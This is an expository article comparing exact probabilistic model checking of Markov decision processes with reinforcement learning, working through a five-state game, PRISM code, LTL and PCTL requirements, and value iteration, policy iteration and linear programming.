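# What exact verification of Markov decision processes guarantees and reinforcement learning usually does not

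## Markov decision processes, strategies and two ways to find one

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, a decision-maker picks one of the actions available in the current state. The process then moves to a next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now widely used. Examples in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2013) include robots with unreliable sensors, electronic devices that switch between power states, and attackers who try to guess a PIN.

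Two research communities look for good ways of making the choices. In probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification, someone writes down the whole process and a precise requirement, and a program computes the best probability or expected cost that any way of choosing can achieve. In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, observes what follows and improves its choices. RL can be used for processes that nobody can write down in full, but training often produces a controller that seems to work, without a proved probability or expected cost.

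### A model with five states

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a triple $(S, A, \delta)$. The states make up $S$ and the actions make up $A$, and there are finitely many of each. Given a state and an action, the transition function $\delta$ returns the probability of each possible next state. Some actions may be unavailable in some states, so $\delta$ need not be defined for every pair, but every state must have at least one available action. If every state has exactly one, there is nothing to choose, and the MDP is an ordinary Markov chain.

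In a small example, a player starts in state I and wants to reach the goal by either a top route (action t) or a bottom route (action b).

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| I | t | T with probability 0.1, stay in I with 0.9 |
| I | b | B, always |
| T | t | goal with probability 0.8, B with 0.2 |
| B | t | I, always |
| B | b | goal with probability 0.5, failure with 0.5 |

The goal and failure states each have a single action, which loops back to the same state, so a player who enters either one stays there. The top route is slow because t usually leaves the player in I, but the bottom route is quick and risky.

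### Strategies and what they achieve

A strategy is a rule that picks the next action. RL researchers call it a policy, and older verification papers call it a scheduler or an adversary. In general, a strategy can depend on the whole history and can choose actions at random. The simplest kind is the memoryless deterministic strategy, which always picks the same action in a given state. The example has only four of these, since the player has a choice only in I and B.

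Once a strategy fixes every choice, the process is purely random and is called the induced Markov chain. For the strategy "always t", deleting the two rows for b from the table gives this chain. Every path through the chain has a definite probability. For example, the path that stays in I once, moves to T and then goes directly to the goal has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

The reachability probability is the probability of ever entering a given set of target states, with no time limit. Adding up paths one at a time would take forever, but a few equations do the job. Write $x_I$, $x_T$ and $x_B$ for the probability of reaching the goal from each state under "always t". Then

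$$x_I = 0.1\,x_T + 0.9\,x_I, \qquad x_T = 0.8 + 0.2\,x_B, \qquad x_B = x_I.$$

The first equation gives $x_I = x_T$, so all three numbers are equal, and $x = 0.8 + 0.2x$ has the single solution $x = 1$. Bad luck in T only delays the player, who goes to B and then back to I to try again.

The average time to finish is an example of an expected reward. To define one, we attach a number to each state, add up the numbers along each path, and take the average over all paths. The numbers are called rewards even when they represent costs. If I, T and B each get 1 and the two final states get 0, the total is the number of steps. Getting out of I takes ten steps on average, so $E_I = 10 + E_T$. Also, $E_T = 1 + 0.2\,E_B$ and $E_B = 1 + E_I$. Substituting gives $E_I = 11.2 + 0.2\,E_I$, so $E_I = 14$.

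The same arithmetic covers the other three strategies:

| Action in I | Action in B | Reaches goal | Reaches failure | Average steps until the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| t | b | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
| b | b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| b | t | 0 | 0 | never ends |

The last row is the odd one. The player shuttles between I and B forever, and neither wins nor loses.

The value of a state is the best result that any strategy achieves from it, including strategies that use memory or coin tosses. There are infinitely many such strategies, but a table with four rows is enough to find the value here, because in a finite MDP some memoryless deterministic strategy is always optimal for reachability and, as Hartmanns and colleagues note, for expected reward. So the value of I is 1, and "always t" attains it.

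A memoryless strategy is no longer enough if the player must reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. With two steps left in I, playing b twice wins with probability 0.5, while playing t twice wins with probability 0.08. With three steps left, it is better to try t first and switch to b if t fails, which wins with probability 0.54. The best action in I therefore depends on how many steps are left. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that step-bounded requirements call for strategies with finite memory. A strategy for an MDP can be best only for a stated requirement, and the next section explains how to state one.

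### A full description or a stream of samples

A model checker works from the information in the transition table, as the calculations above did. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the procedure in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, applying Storm, a widely used open-source model checker, to a cooperative children's board game. Players throw a die each round. Four faces name a type of fruit to pick, one lets the player choose any fruit, and one moves a raven a step closer to the orchard. The players win if they pick all sixteen pieces of fruit before the raven has taken five steps.

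The user describes the rules in a program, including the probability 1/6 for each face. Software expands the description into an explicit MDP with 22,469 states. Without playing any games, Storm then solves a system of equations of the kind shown above, with one unknown per state, and finds that the best achievable probability of winning is about 0.6314. It can also return a strategy that achieves this probability.

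An RL program starts with much less information. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard assumption that the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting state, but not the transition probabilities. It can try out any strategy in a simulator and watch the resulting run. Usually the environment also returns a reward, a number after each action, and the learner tries to maximise the total, most often a discounted total in which later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that in a typical problem the states and actions may be complicated enough to need nonlinear models for their transitions, which rules out a lookup table like the one above.

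The five-state example shows how lacking the table can mislead a learner. Suppose the learner receives reward 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. If it tries t in state I twenty times, the chance that it stays in I every time and never reaches T is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 per cent. Until it has seen T, nothing in its data distinguishes t from an action that does nothing, while b followed by b earns the reward half the time. More attempts will correct this, but how many are enough depends on the 0.1 probability that t reaches T, which the learner does not know.

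Anyone who has the full table can generate as many samples as they like, so people also run RL on processes they could in principle write down but whose tables would be too large to solve. Samples, however, yield only estimates of the table.

### All strategies, one strategy, or a good one

When a system contains choices, asking whether it meets a requirement can mean several things. Kwiatkowska and Parker define verification as checking whether the requirement holds under every possible strategy, and strategy synthesis as finding one strategy under which it holds, if one exists.

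In the example, the requirement that the probability of failure is at most 0.5 passes verification, since the worst strategy reaches failure with probability exactly 0.5. The requirement that the player reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 does not pass, because a player may move between I and B forever. Synthesis only has to find one strategy that meets this requirement, and "always t" does so with a probability well above 0.9. Verification and synthesis use nearly the same computation. To verify an upper limit on failure, one computes the maximum probability of failure over all strategies and compares it with the limit. To synthesise a strategy that reaches the goal, one computes the maximum probability of reaching it and keeps the strategy that attains this maximum.

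Which question to ask depends on who makes the choices. If the controller being designed makes them, one good strategy is enough. If they represent something outside the designer's control, such as the order in which parallel components of a network run or the moves of an attacker, the result must hold for all strategies. Confusing the two cases is a serious error, because a synthesised strategy's 99 per cent success rate is not guaranteed when someone else picks the actions.

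A model checker can also check a single existing strategy, a more modest task that matters a good deal for RL. Applying the strategy to the MDP gives its induced Markov chain, which the model checker then analyses. Volk and colleagues do this with the strategy that maximises the chance of winning the orchard game. Under that strategy, Storm computes a probability of 0.773 of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives. With a strategy designed for the cherries alone, the probability is 0.912.

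This check works the same way wherever the strategy came from. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies it to learned strategies that choose their actions at random. The strategy's probabilities and the MDP's probabilities combine into one chain, which Storm analyses. The check can therefore prove a number for a learned strategy too. But it needs the transition probabilities, and many people use RL because they do not have them.

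### The claim, and the word "exact"

In *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, a paper on deriving strategies for probabilistic programs, Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023) write that "RL usually does not provide strict guarantees about the resulting strategy". They contrast this with the "exact analysis" of MDPs, by which they mean finding provably correct strategies, and call such analysis one of the primary problems of probabilistic model checking.

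The line comes from their discussion of related work, where they do not argue for it. It is the common view among verification researchers, and others put it more strongly. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on synthesising verified controllers, holds that deep RL, which uses neural networks, has no mechanism for guaranteeing safe behaviour across a given set of scenarios. By contrast, Palasamudram and colleagues point out that RL has strong theorems for ordinary reward-based objectives. Some guarantee convergence to an optimal strategy in the limit, and others, called PAC guarantees, promise near-optimal results with high probability after finitely many samples.

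These positions conflict less than they seem to. Batz and colleagues wrote "usually", and their claim is about the strategy a user has when training stops. A theorem about what happens in the limit doesn't quantify how good that strategy is. The PAC theorems do cover finite training runs, so the claim should be tested against them, and how far it holds depends on the conditions they require.

"Exact" covers two kinds of result. In the strict sense, the answer is the true value as a fraction, such as the winning probability of 145/216 that Volk and colleagues give for one position in a small version of the orchard game. Solvers that use rational arithmetic throughout can produce such answers, but they tend to be slower. In the looser sense, the answer is an approximation with a proved limit on its error. Value-iteration algorithms are the most common in practice, and Hartmanns and colleagues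 call one sound if its result $\bar v$ is guaranteed to lie within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the true value $v$. The distance can be absolute, $|v - \bar v| \le \varepsilon$, or relative, $|v - \bar v| \le \varepsilon v$.

For most purposes the looser kind is just as good, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the margin that matters. Storm's default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 for the orchard game instead of 0.6314. That answer is within the tolerance, but it can't be used to show that the players can win at least 60 per cent of the time. A result is hard to use without its $\varepsilon$, and some solvers print many digits without a proved bound on the error.

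A result can be exact in either sense even if the model is wrong. Kwiatkowska and Parker say that synthesis yields controllers that are guaranteed correct, "at least with respect to the specified model and property". Theorems about RL likewise apply to the process that produced the samples, which may be a simulator. Suppose that in the real system action t in state T leads straight to failure with probability 0.01, that its probability of leading straight to the goal is lower by the same amount, and that the table omits this. "Always t" then reaches the goal with probability 0.9875 in the real system, although the proof that it does so with probability 1 is still correct for the table.

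## Stating the requirement formally

A model checker needs a description of the process and a requirement, each in a language with a fixed meaning. Volk and colleagues list several options for the description. A common one is the language of PRISM, an older model checker, and Storm accepts its language too. Another is JANI, a format for moving models between tools, which people rarely write by hand.

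### Writing down the model

In the PRISM language, the five-state game looks like this:

```
mdp

module game
  s : [0..4] init 0;  // 0=I, 1=T, 2=B, 3=goal, 4=failure

  [t]    s=0  -> 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.9:(s'=0);
  [b]    s=0  -> 1:(s'=2);
  [t]    s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=2);
  [t]    s=2  -> 1:(s'=0);
  [b]    s=2  -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=4);
  [done] s>=3 -> 1:true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=3;
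label "failure" = s=4;
label "over" = s>=3;

rewards "steps"
  s<=2 : 1;
endrewards
```

The module has one variable, `s`, which starts at 0. Each line with an arrow is a command. PRISM's *Commands* page defines a command as a guard (a condition on the current state) and one or more updates with their probabilities. The name in square brackets is the action, and `s'` is the value of `s` after the step. Two commands have the guard `s=0`, so the player has a choice in state I. The labels name sets of states used in requirements, and the rewards block counts the steps until the game ends.

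For five states, this is longer than a table, but the language becomes worthwhile when a state consists of several variables. Volk and colleagues write the orchard game as three modules, one for the player and the die, one for the trees and one for the raven. Modules that share an action name perform that action together. For example, `pickAPPLE` ends the turn in the player's module and removes an apple in the trees' module. The full description takes about a hundred lines and produces all 22,469 states.

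PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command do not add up to 1, but no tool can detect that a 0.8 should have been 0.7. Volk and colleagues suggest simulating and drawing the model before checking anything.

### Reaching, avoiding, deadlines and costs

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe the core of PRISM's requirement language. It has two main operators. P is for the probability that a run meets a condition, and R is for an expected reward. Either can carry a limit, as in `P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ]`, which gives a yes or no. Either can also ask for the best or worst value over all strategies, which gives a number. These are some queries for the game, with their answers from state I:

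| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability: how likely can the player make it to reach the goal? | `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` | 1 |
| Safety: how likely is it, at worst, that the player never fails? | `Pmin=? [ G !"failure" ]` | 0.5 |
| Step-bounded: how likely can the player make it to reach the goal within three steps? | `Pmax=? [ F<=3 "goal" ]` | 0.54 |
| Expected cost: how few steps can the game take on average? | `R{"steps"}min=? [ F "over" ]` | 2 |
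| Expected cost: how few steps can it take on average to reach the goal? | `R{"steps"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | 14 |

The last two queries differ by one word, but the answers are 2 and 14. They differ because, under a convention that Kwiatkowska and Parker spell out, a run that never reaches the target has infinite cost. Any strategy with a positive chance of failure therefore has an infinite expected cost. That rules out the quick route and leaves "always t" as the best remaining strategy. Someone who wanted a fast game and someone who wanted a sure win could both describe their query as "minimise the expected number of steps".

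Safety queries need no new algorithm, because the probability of never failing is 1 minus the probability of reaching failure. But safety alone is a weak requirement, since the player who moves between I and B forever satisfies it with probability 1.

### Requirements on whole runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) covers more complicated patterns. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite run, and the P operator around it turns this into a probability. Formulas consist of labels, the usual "and", "or" and "not", and a few temporal operators. Here are the operators and some useful combinations, with a delivery robot as the example:

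| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a holds in the next state | The robot is at the charger one step from now |
| a U b | b holds eventually, and a holds until then | The hatch stays shut until the robot is at the door |
| F a | a holds eventually | The parcel arrives |
| G a | a holds always | The robot stays off the stairs |
| G F a | a holds infinitely often | The robot keeps coming back to the charger |
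| F G a | from some point on, a holds always | The robot eventually parks for good |
| G (a → F b) | b follows every a, sooner or later | Every order leads to a delivery |

Formulas can also include deadlines. "Within two steps" is short for "now, in the next state, or in the one after that", so step bounds make formulas shorter without letting them express anything new.

### From a formula to a reachability problem

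Suppose a robot stands in a hub h with one door to room a and another to room b. From either room, the only action leads back to h, and every move succeeds. The requirement is to visit both rooms in any order, written as (F a) ∧ (F b).

A memoryless deterministic strategy always takes the same door out of h, so it never reaches the other room and satisfies the requirement with probability 0. The robot can do better by alternating between the doors. The standard method, as described by Kwiatkowska and Parker, derives this automatically in four steps.

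First, software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state according to the labels along the run. Four states are enough for this formula: "neither room visited", "only a", "only b" and "both". The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that each run leads to exactly one sequence of automaton states. Its acceptance condition identifies the runs that satisfy the formula. In the usual type, the Rabin automaton, this condition is a list of pairs of state sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second set infinitely often. One pair is enough here, with an empty first set and only "both" in the second. The automaton never leaves "both", so it accepts exactly the runs that lead to that state.

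Second, the software combines the MDP and the automaton into another MDP, called the product, whose states are pairs such as (h, only a). There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the robot can reach eight of them from (h, neither). The product has the same actions and probabilities as the original MDP, because the automaton only changes state in response to the MDP's moves.

Third, it looks for end components, sets of states in which a strategy can stay forever while visiting all of them. The product has three important ones:

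- (h, only a) and (a, only a), where the robot goes back to room a forever;
- (h, only b) and (b, only b), the same with room b;
- the three pairs that contain "both".

Only the last of these satisfies the acceptance condition.

Finally, we compute the highest probability with which the robot can reach an accepting end component. This is an ordinary reachability problem on the product, which the solvers in the next section handle. In this example, the probability is 1.

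A memoryless deterministic strategy is enough for reachability, so one exists for the product. It takes the door to a in (h, neither) and the door to b in (h, only a). These are different actions in the same state h of the original MDP, so the robot needs memory there. The controller runs the automaton and uses its current state as that memory, choosing each action from the current room and the automaton state.

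A robot that tossed a coin in h would also visit both rooms eventually, without any memory, but it would take five steps on average instead of three. If each trip out of the hub had a 10 per cent chance of a fatal breakdown, a robot that alternates would visit both rooms with probability 0.81, compared with about 0.74 for one that tosses a fair coin, the best memoryless strategy.

End components matter more when the requirement concerns the infinite future. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, a robot on a grid of six cells has to avoid a hazard and visit a certain cell infinitely often. Two neighbouring cells form an accepting end component, since the robot can go back and forth between them forever. Once a run has entered an accepting end component, the strategy can satisfy the rest of the formula with probability 1. The robot can reach these two cells safely with probability at most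 0.1, so 0.1 is also the maximum probability of satisfying the whole requirement. A memoryless strategy is enough here.

The method computes maximum probabilities. For a minimum, it computes the maximum for the negated formula and subtracts that from 1.

### What a longer formula costs

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. The doubly exponential growth comes from the number of states the automaton can have. Simple queries like those for the five-state game need no automaton, and their running time grows only linearly with the length of the formula. In practice, formulas are usually short and models are large, so the size of the model often matters more.

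A formula's length does not always indicate how hard it is to check. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) compares two requirements about *m* sets of target states. Deciding whether some strategy visits every set with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. Deciding whether some strategy visits every set infinitely often with probability 1 takes only polynomial time, although it sounds like a stronger requirement.

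To check that a robot has visited every room at least once, the automaton must track which rooms remain. Two rooms require four automaton states, and twenty require about a million. If the robot must instead keep visiting every room forever, it doesn't matter which rooms it visited in its first hundred steps. It only has to reach an end component that contains every room and then keep visiting them in turn.

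### Several requirements at once

Now suppose the doors lock behind the robot, so once it enters a or b, it can never leave. The designer wants it to end up in a with probability at least 0.5 and in b with probability at least 0.5. Memory doesn't help, since there is only one decision to make. A deterministic strategy gives one room probability 1 and the other 0, so the only strategy that works is to toss a fair coin.

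Kwiatkowska and Parker give a less artificial case, using the robot on six cells. They treat avoiding the hazard and visiting the chosen cell infinitely often as separate objectives. If the robot must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.7, the highest possible probability of visiting the cell infinitely often is 41/180, or about 0.23. The strategy that achieves this goes east from the starting cell with probability 0.32 and south with probability 0.68. The probability is higher than the earlier 0.1 because the single formula counted only runs that met both objectives, whereas now some runs can avoid the hazard while others visit the cell. A designer who writes two separate requirements but needs both to hold in the same run will get a misleadingly high probability.

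The algorithm is similar to the one for a single formula. It builds a product with one automaton per requirement, then solves a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It can also compute the whole trade-off, which is how much of one probability the designer must give up to gain some of the other.

Some designers will not want a controller that makes random choices, for example because its behaviour is hard to reproduce in testing. Ruling out randomness can lower the achievable values and make the search for a strategy harder. Gerlach and colleagues study requirements that compare probabilities, such as "the robot reaches a and b equally often". Several such problems that are easy for general strategies become NP-hard when the strategy must be memoryless and deterministic.

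### Requirements with probabilities inside them

LTL cannot express "with probability at least 0.9, the robot never enters a state from which its chance of getting home is below 0.6". The inner condition depends on the probabilities of many possible futures, but an LTL formula can only describe one run. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express this requirement because it allows one P operator inside another. Such logics are called branching because they describe the tree of possible futures.

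Verifying a PCTL formula on an MDP is manageable because the checker can handle each P operator separately and may use a different worst-case strategy for each. Synthesis is harder because a single strategy has to satisfy the outer condition and all the inner ones together, and its later choices affect which inner conditions are true now.

In *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006), Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved that this problem is undecidable when strategies may depend on the history, so no program can correctly answer, for every MDP and every formula, whether a suitable strategy exists. Their proof encodes the computations of a counter machine, a simple computer with unlimited counters, as a synthesis problem. It needs only a few operators, one of which requires an event to have probability exactly 5/8, though any other value strictly between 0 and 1 would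 work. The problem is still undecidable when strategies are limited to finite memory.

There are several ways to get a solvable problem back:

- **Simpler strategies.** For memoryless deterministic strategies, the problem is NP-complete. There are only finitely many of them, and checking one is fast.
- **No intermediate probabilities.** Brázdil and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for formulas that only say "eventually with probability 1", "eventually with positive probability" and "always with probability 1".
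- **Only requirements that succeed in finite time.** Song, Feng and Zhang showed that synthesis is decidable for this part of PCTL, called co-safe, even for general strategies.
- **Fixed windows.** Bordais and Busatto-Gaston (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, study conditions with a bounded horizon that must hold all along a run. Synthesis is decidable for deterministic strategies and undecidable in general.

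In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) define a fragment called Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), which covers some safety requirements with nested probabilities. It includes the robot requirement above if "getting home" is replaced by "avoiding danger". For each state, their algorithm lists combinations of probabilities that some strategy can achieve together. It starts with conditions that a strategy can maintain forever with certainty, then adds combinations as it works backwards through the MDP. The strategy it produces uses the current combination as its memory.

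The algorithm is sound, meaning that a strategy exists for every combination on the list. It also finds a strategy whenever the requirement could still be met if all its thresholds were slightly higher. But if the requirement is impossible, the algorithm runs forever without reporting that no strategy exists. During a long run, a user therefore cannot tell whether no strategy exists or the algorithm has not found one yet.

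Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small grids, of 7 × 7 and 9 × 10 cells, where a robot slips more often near some of the edges. On the first grid, the best strategy for the nested requirement had a higher average risk of ending up somewhere unsafe than an alternative route, but it was less likely to put the robot in a position where the danger was already high. A plain safety requirement would have favoured the alternative route.

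Their overview table lists synthesis for full PCTL as "unknown", but the 2006 proof settles it. The proof uses only the operators "eventually" and "always", which are both in PCTL, and "exactly 5/8" can be expressed as two lower limits: a probability of at least 5/8 that the event occurs and at least 3/8 that it does not.

A PCTL requirement may be one that no Markov chain can satisfy, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. Chodil and Kučera (2025) proved this in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, settling a question that had been open for 30 years. For LTL, however, software can test whether a formula contradicts itself before anyone builds a model.

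### A formula or a reward

Hartmanns and colleagues point out that verification normally concerns undiscounted quantities. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually discounts rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's remaining value by a tenth.

The difference can change which strategy is best. Take the earlier reward for the five-state game, 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, which looks like a faithful way of saying "reach the goal". The discounted values from I are:

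| Strategy | Reaches goal | Value at discount 0.95 | Value at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always t | 1 | 0.565 | 0.369 |
| always b | 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.405 |

With the setting at 0.95, "always t" is the best strategy. At 0.9, the best strategy is "always b", which fails half the time. A learning algorithm with no bugs would still return "always b" if it solved the second problem perfectly. The query `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` has no such setting that could be chosen incorrectly.

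In the hub example, if the robot earns 1 each time it enters a room, it can collect the full amount by always going to a. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same for the first visit to a as for the tenth. The designer could instead run the automaton alongside and give the reward when it enters "both". Some methods for learning from LTL requirements use this idea.

Rewards have an advantage in expressing degrees of success. The reachability query gives the same value to winning in 14 steps and winning in 14,000, though almost everyone would prefer the faster win. A reward with a discount or a small penalty per step favors the faster win automatically. In a formal requirement, the designer has to add a deadline or a limit on expected cost and choose a number for it. This takes more work, but it puts the trade-off in writing, where others can question it.

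A formula can also be precise but too weak. Gerlach and colleagues discuss a protocol in which computers in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge into one. The classical requirement is that, with probability 1, exactly one token eventually remains. The protocol satisfies this, but so does a broken version in which one computer never passes its token on. To distinguish the two versions, Gerlach and colleagues had to also require that neighbouring computers hold a token infinitely often with equal probability.

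## Computing the best value and extracting a strategy

Answering most of the queries in the previous section requires finding the highest probability with which any strategy reaches a set of target states. The three standard methods are value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. All three start from equations that relate the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

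### The Bellman equations

Write $x_s$ for the value of state $s$ and $G$ for the set of target states. Then $x_s = 1$ for every $s$ in $G$, and for every other state

$$x_s = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s') \, x_{s'},$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$. These are the Bellman equations. The sum is the average value of the next state under action $a$, and the maximum picks the best action. For the five-state game, with F for the failure state, they are

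$$x_I = \max(0.1\,x_T + 0.9\,x_I,\; x_B), \quad x_T = 0.8 + 0.2\,x_B, \quad x_B = \max(x_I,\; 0.5 + 0.5\,x_F), \quad x_F = x_F.$$

Any number satisfies the last equation, although the true value of the failure state is 0. Loops that a player can leave also let wrong values satisfy the equations. Suppose that bad luck in T led to failure instead of to B. The best probability of winning from I or B would then be 0.8, but 0.95 for both states would also satisfy the equations. This is because 0.95 would be correct for I if B were worth 0.95, since b leads from I to B, and correct for B if I were worth 0.95.

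The true values satisfy the equations and are the least solution, meaning that no other non-negative solution is smaller in any state. The best probability of reaching the target within 0 steps is 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, which is no larger than any solution. Putting smaller numbers into the right-hand sides never produces larger results, so the best probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and more steps also stay at or below every solution. As the number of steps grows, these probabilities rise to the true values, which therefore cannot exceed any solution either.

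### Finding the states with value 0 and 1

Model checkers usually begin with an analysis that considers only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Hartmanns and colleagues note that this is often much faster than the numerical work.

To find the states with value 0, a program works backwards from the target. It collects every state with an action that can lead to the target, then every state with an action that can lead to one of those, and so on. The states it never collects have value 0. In the game, only the failure state has value 0.

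Finding the states with value 1 takes a loop inside a loop:

1. Let U be the set of all states.
2. Let R be the set of target states. Add a state to R if it has an action that can lead into R and cannot lead outside U. Continue until there is nothing to add.
3. If R is smaller than U, replace U by R and go back to step 2. Otherwise, every state in U has value 1.

In the game, the first pass collects every state except failure. The second pass excludes b in B because it can lead to failure. T joins R first because t can lead to the goal, then I because t can lead to T, and then B because t leads to I. No state drops out, so I, T and B all have value 1. A player who stays in this set always has another chance to reach the goal, and that chance never falls below some fixed positive number.

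This settles the game without any arithmetic, and the answer would be the same if the probability of getting from I to T were 0.001 instead of 0.1. From the start of the orchard game, the players can neither force a win nor be certain to lose, so the program has to calculate the probability of winning.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. It puts these numbers into the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations, takes the results as the new numbers, and repeats. Each round is one Bellman update of every state. For the five-state game, without using the graph analysis, the rounds look like this:

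| Round | I | T | B | Best action in I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | tie |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | b |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t |
| 4 | 0.576 | 0.9 | 0.54 | t |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.938 | 0.715 | t |
| 50 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.988 | t |

In round 3, t in state I gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, which is higher than the 0.5 from b. The values 0.5 and 0.54 match the best probabilities of winning within two and three steps given earlier, because $n$ rounds of value iteration compute the best probability of success within $n$ steps. A step-bounded query therefore needs only as many rounds as it has steps. For the query without a time limit, the values approach 1 but never reach it. Each later round removes between 7 and 8 per cent of the remaining error in I, so it takes roughly 170 rounds to get within one millionth of 1.

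For expected rewards, the update adds the reward of the current state:

$$x_{i+1}(s) = \mathrm{rew}(s) + \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, x_i(s').$$

If the rewards represent costs, a minimum replaces the maximum. If there is a discount factor $\gamma$, it multiplies the sum.

Discounting makes it easy to decide when to stop, because every round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), which dates from 1995, gives a stopping rule. Once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ in a round, the strategy that picks the best action in each state is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Without discounting, small changes don't prove that the values are close to correct, a problem the next section covers.

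### Policy iteration

Policy iteration improves a strategy instead of a list of numbers. It starts with any memoryless deterministic strategy and alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the value of every state in the induced Markov chain by solving a system of linear equations.
2. In each state, look for an action that gives a better result with these values. If there is one, switch to it.

It stops when no state switches. Starting from "always b", it solves the game in three rounds:

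| Action in I | Action in B | $x_I$ | $x_T$ | $x_B$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t in I would give 0.54, so I switches |
| t | b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t in B would give 0.9, so B switches |
| t | t | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The process must end because there are finitely many strategies and each new one is better than the last. It ends with the exact values if the program solves the linear equations exactly.

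Without discounting, the equations in the first step can have more than one solution. Under the strategy that moves between I and B forever, the equations for these states are $x_I = x_B$ and $x_B = x_I$, which hold for any number assigned to both. The program must therefore first find the states from which the current strategy cannot reach the goal and set their values to 0. It can then continue normally, and here it would switch to t in I and b in B.

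### Linear programming

To turn the Bellman equations into a linear program, we replace each maximum by a separate inequality for each action. The program for the highest reachability probability is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, x_{s'} \ \text{ for all } s \notin G,\ a \in A(s),$$

with $x_s = 1$ in the target states and all variables between 0 and 1. The inequalities force each $x_s$ to be at least as large as the true value, and the minimisation brings it down to that value.

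We can do this by hand for the game. The inequality for t in I simplifies to $x_I \ge x_T$. Together with $x_B \ge x_I$ and $x_T \ge 0.8 + 0.2\,x_B$, it gives $x_B \ge 0.8 + 0.2\,x_B$, so $x_B \ge 1$. The smallest solution therefore has $x_I = x_T = x_B = 1$.

To compute the lowest probability, the linear program maximises and its inequalities are reversed. The graph analysis must first identify the states where this probability is 0. In the game, a player who wants to avoid the goal can move between I and B forever, so both states have a minimum of 0. Without that information, the linear program returns 0.5 for both.

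Every linear program has a second linear program associated with it, called its dual. Littman and colleagues interpret the dual for a discounted MDP as a flow through the states. One unit of flow starts in each state, and each variable is the amount of flow that leaves a state through a particular action. The total flow out of a state must equal the one unit that starts there plus the discounted flow that arrives there. Choosing each action with probability equal to its share of the flow out of the state gives a strategy. If the flow is optimal, this strategy is optimal, and so is the strategy that always takes the action with the largest flow in each state.

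### Worst-case cost

Let $N$ be the number of states and $M$ the number of actions. One round of value iteration takes on the order of $MN^2$ arithmetic operations if every state can lead to every other, and far fewer if most transitions are impossible. Policy iteration needs about $N^3$ more per round to solve the linear equations. The number of rounds depends heavily on discounting:

| Method | With a fixed discount factor | Without discounting |
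|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | polynomial | exponential |
| Policy iteration, all states at once | polynomial | exponential |
| Linear programming, best known algorithms | polynomial | polynomial |

For value iteration with discounting, Littman and colleagues bound the number of rounds by

$$\frac{B + \log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/(1-\gamma)) + 1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B$ is the number of bits in the longest number in the model. The bound grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and they show with three states that value iteration can really be this slow. One action is free at first but leads to a cost of 1 per step forever. The other costs $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total costs are 99 and 98.01, so the second action is better. Value iteration nevertheless prefers the first for about 458 rounds, because it has not yet added up enough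 of the later costs.

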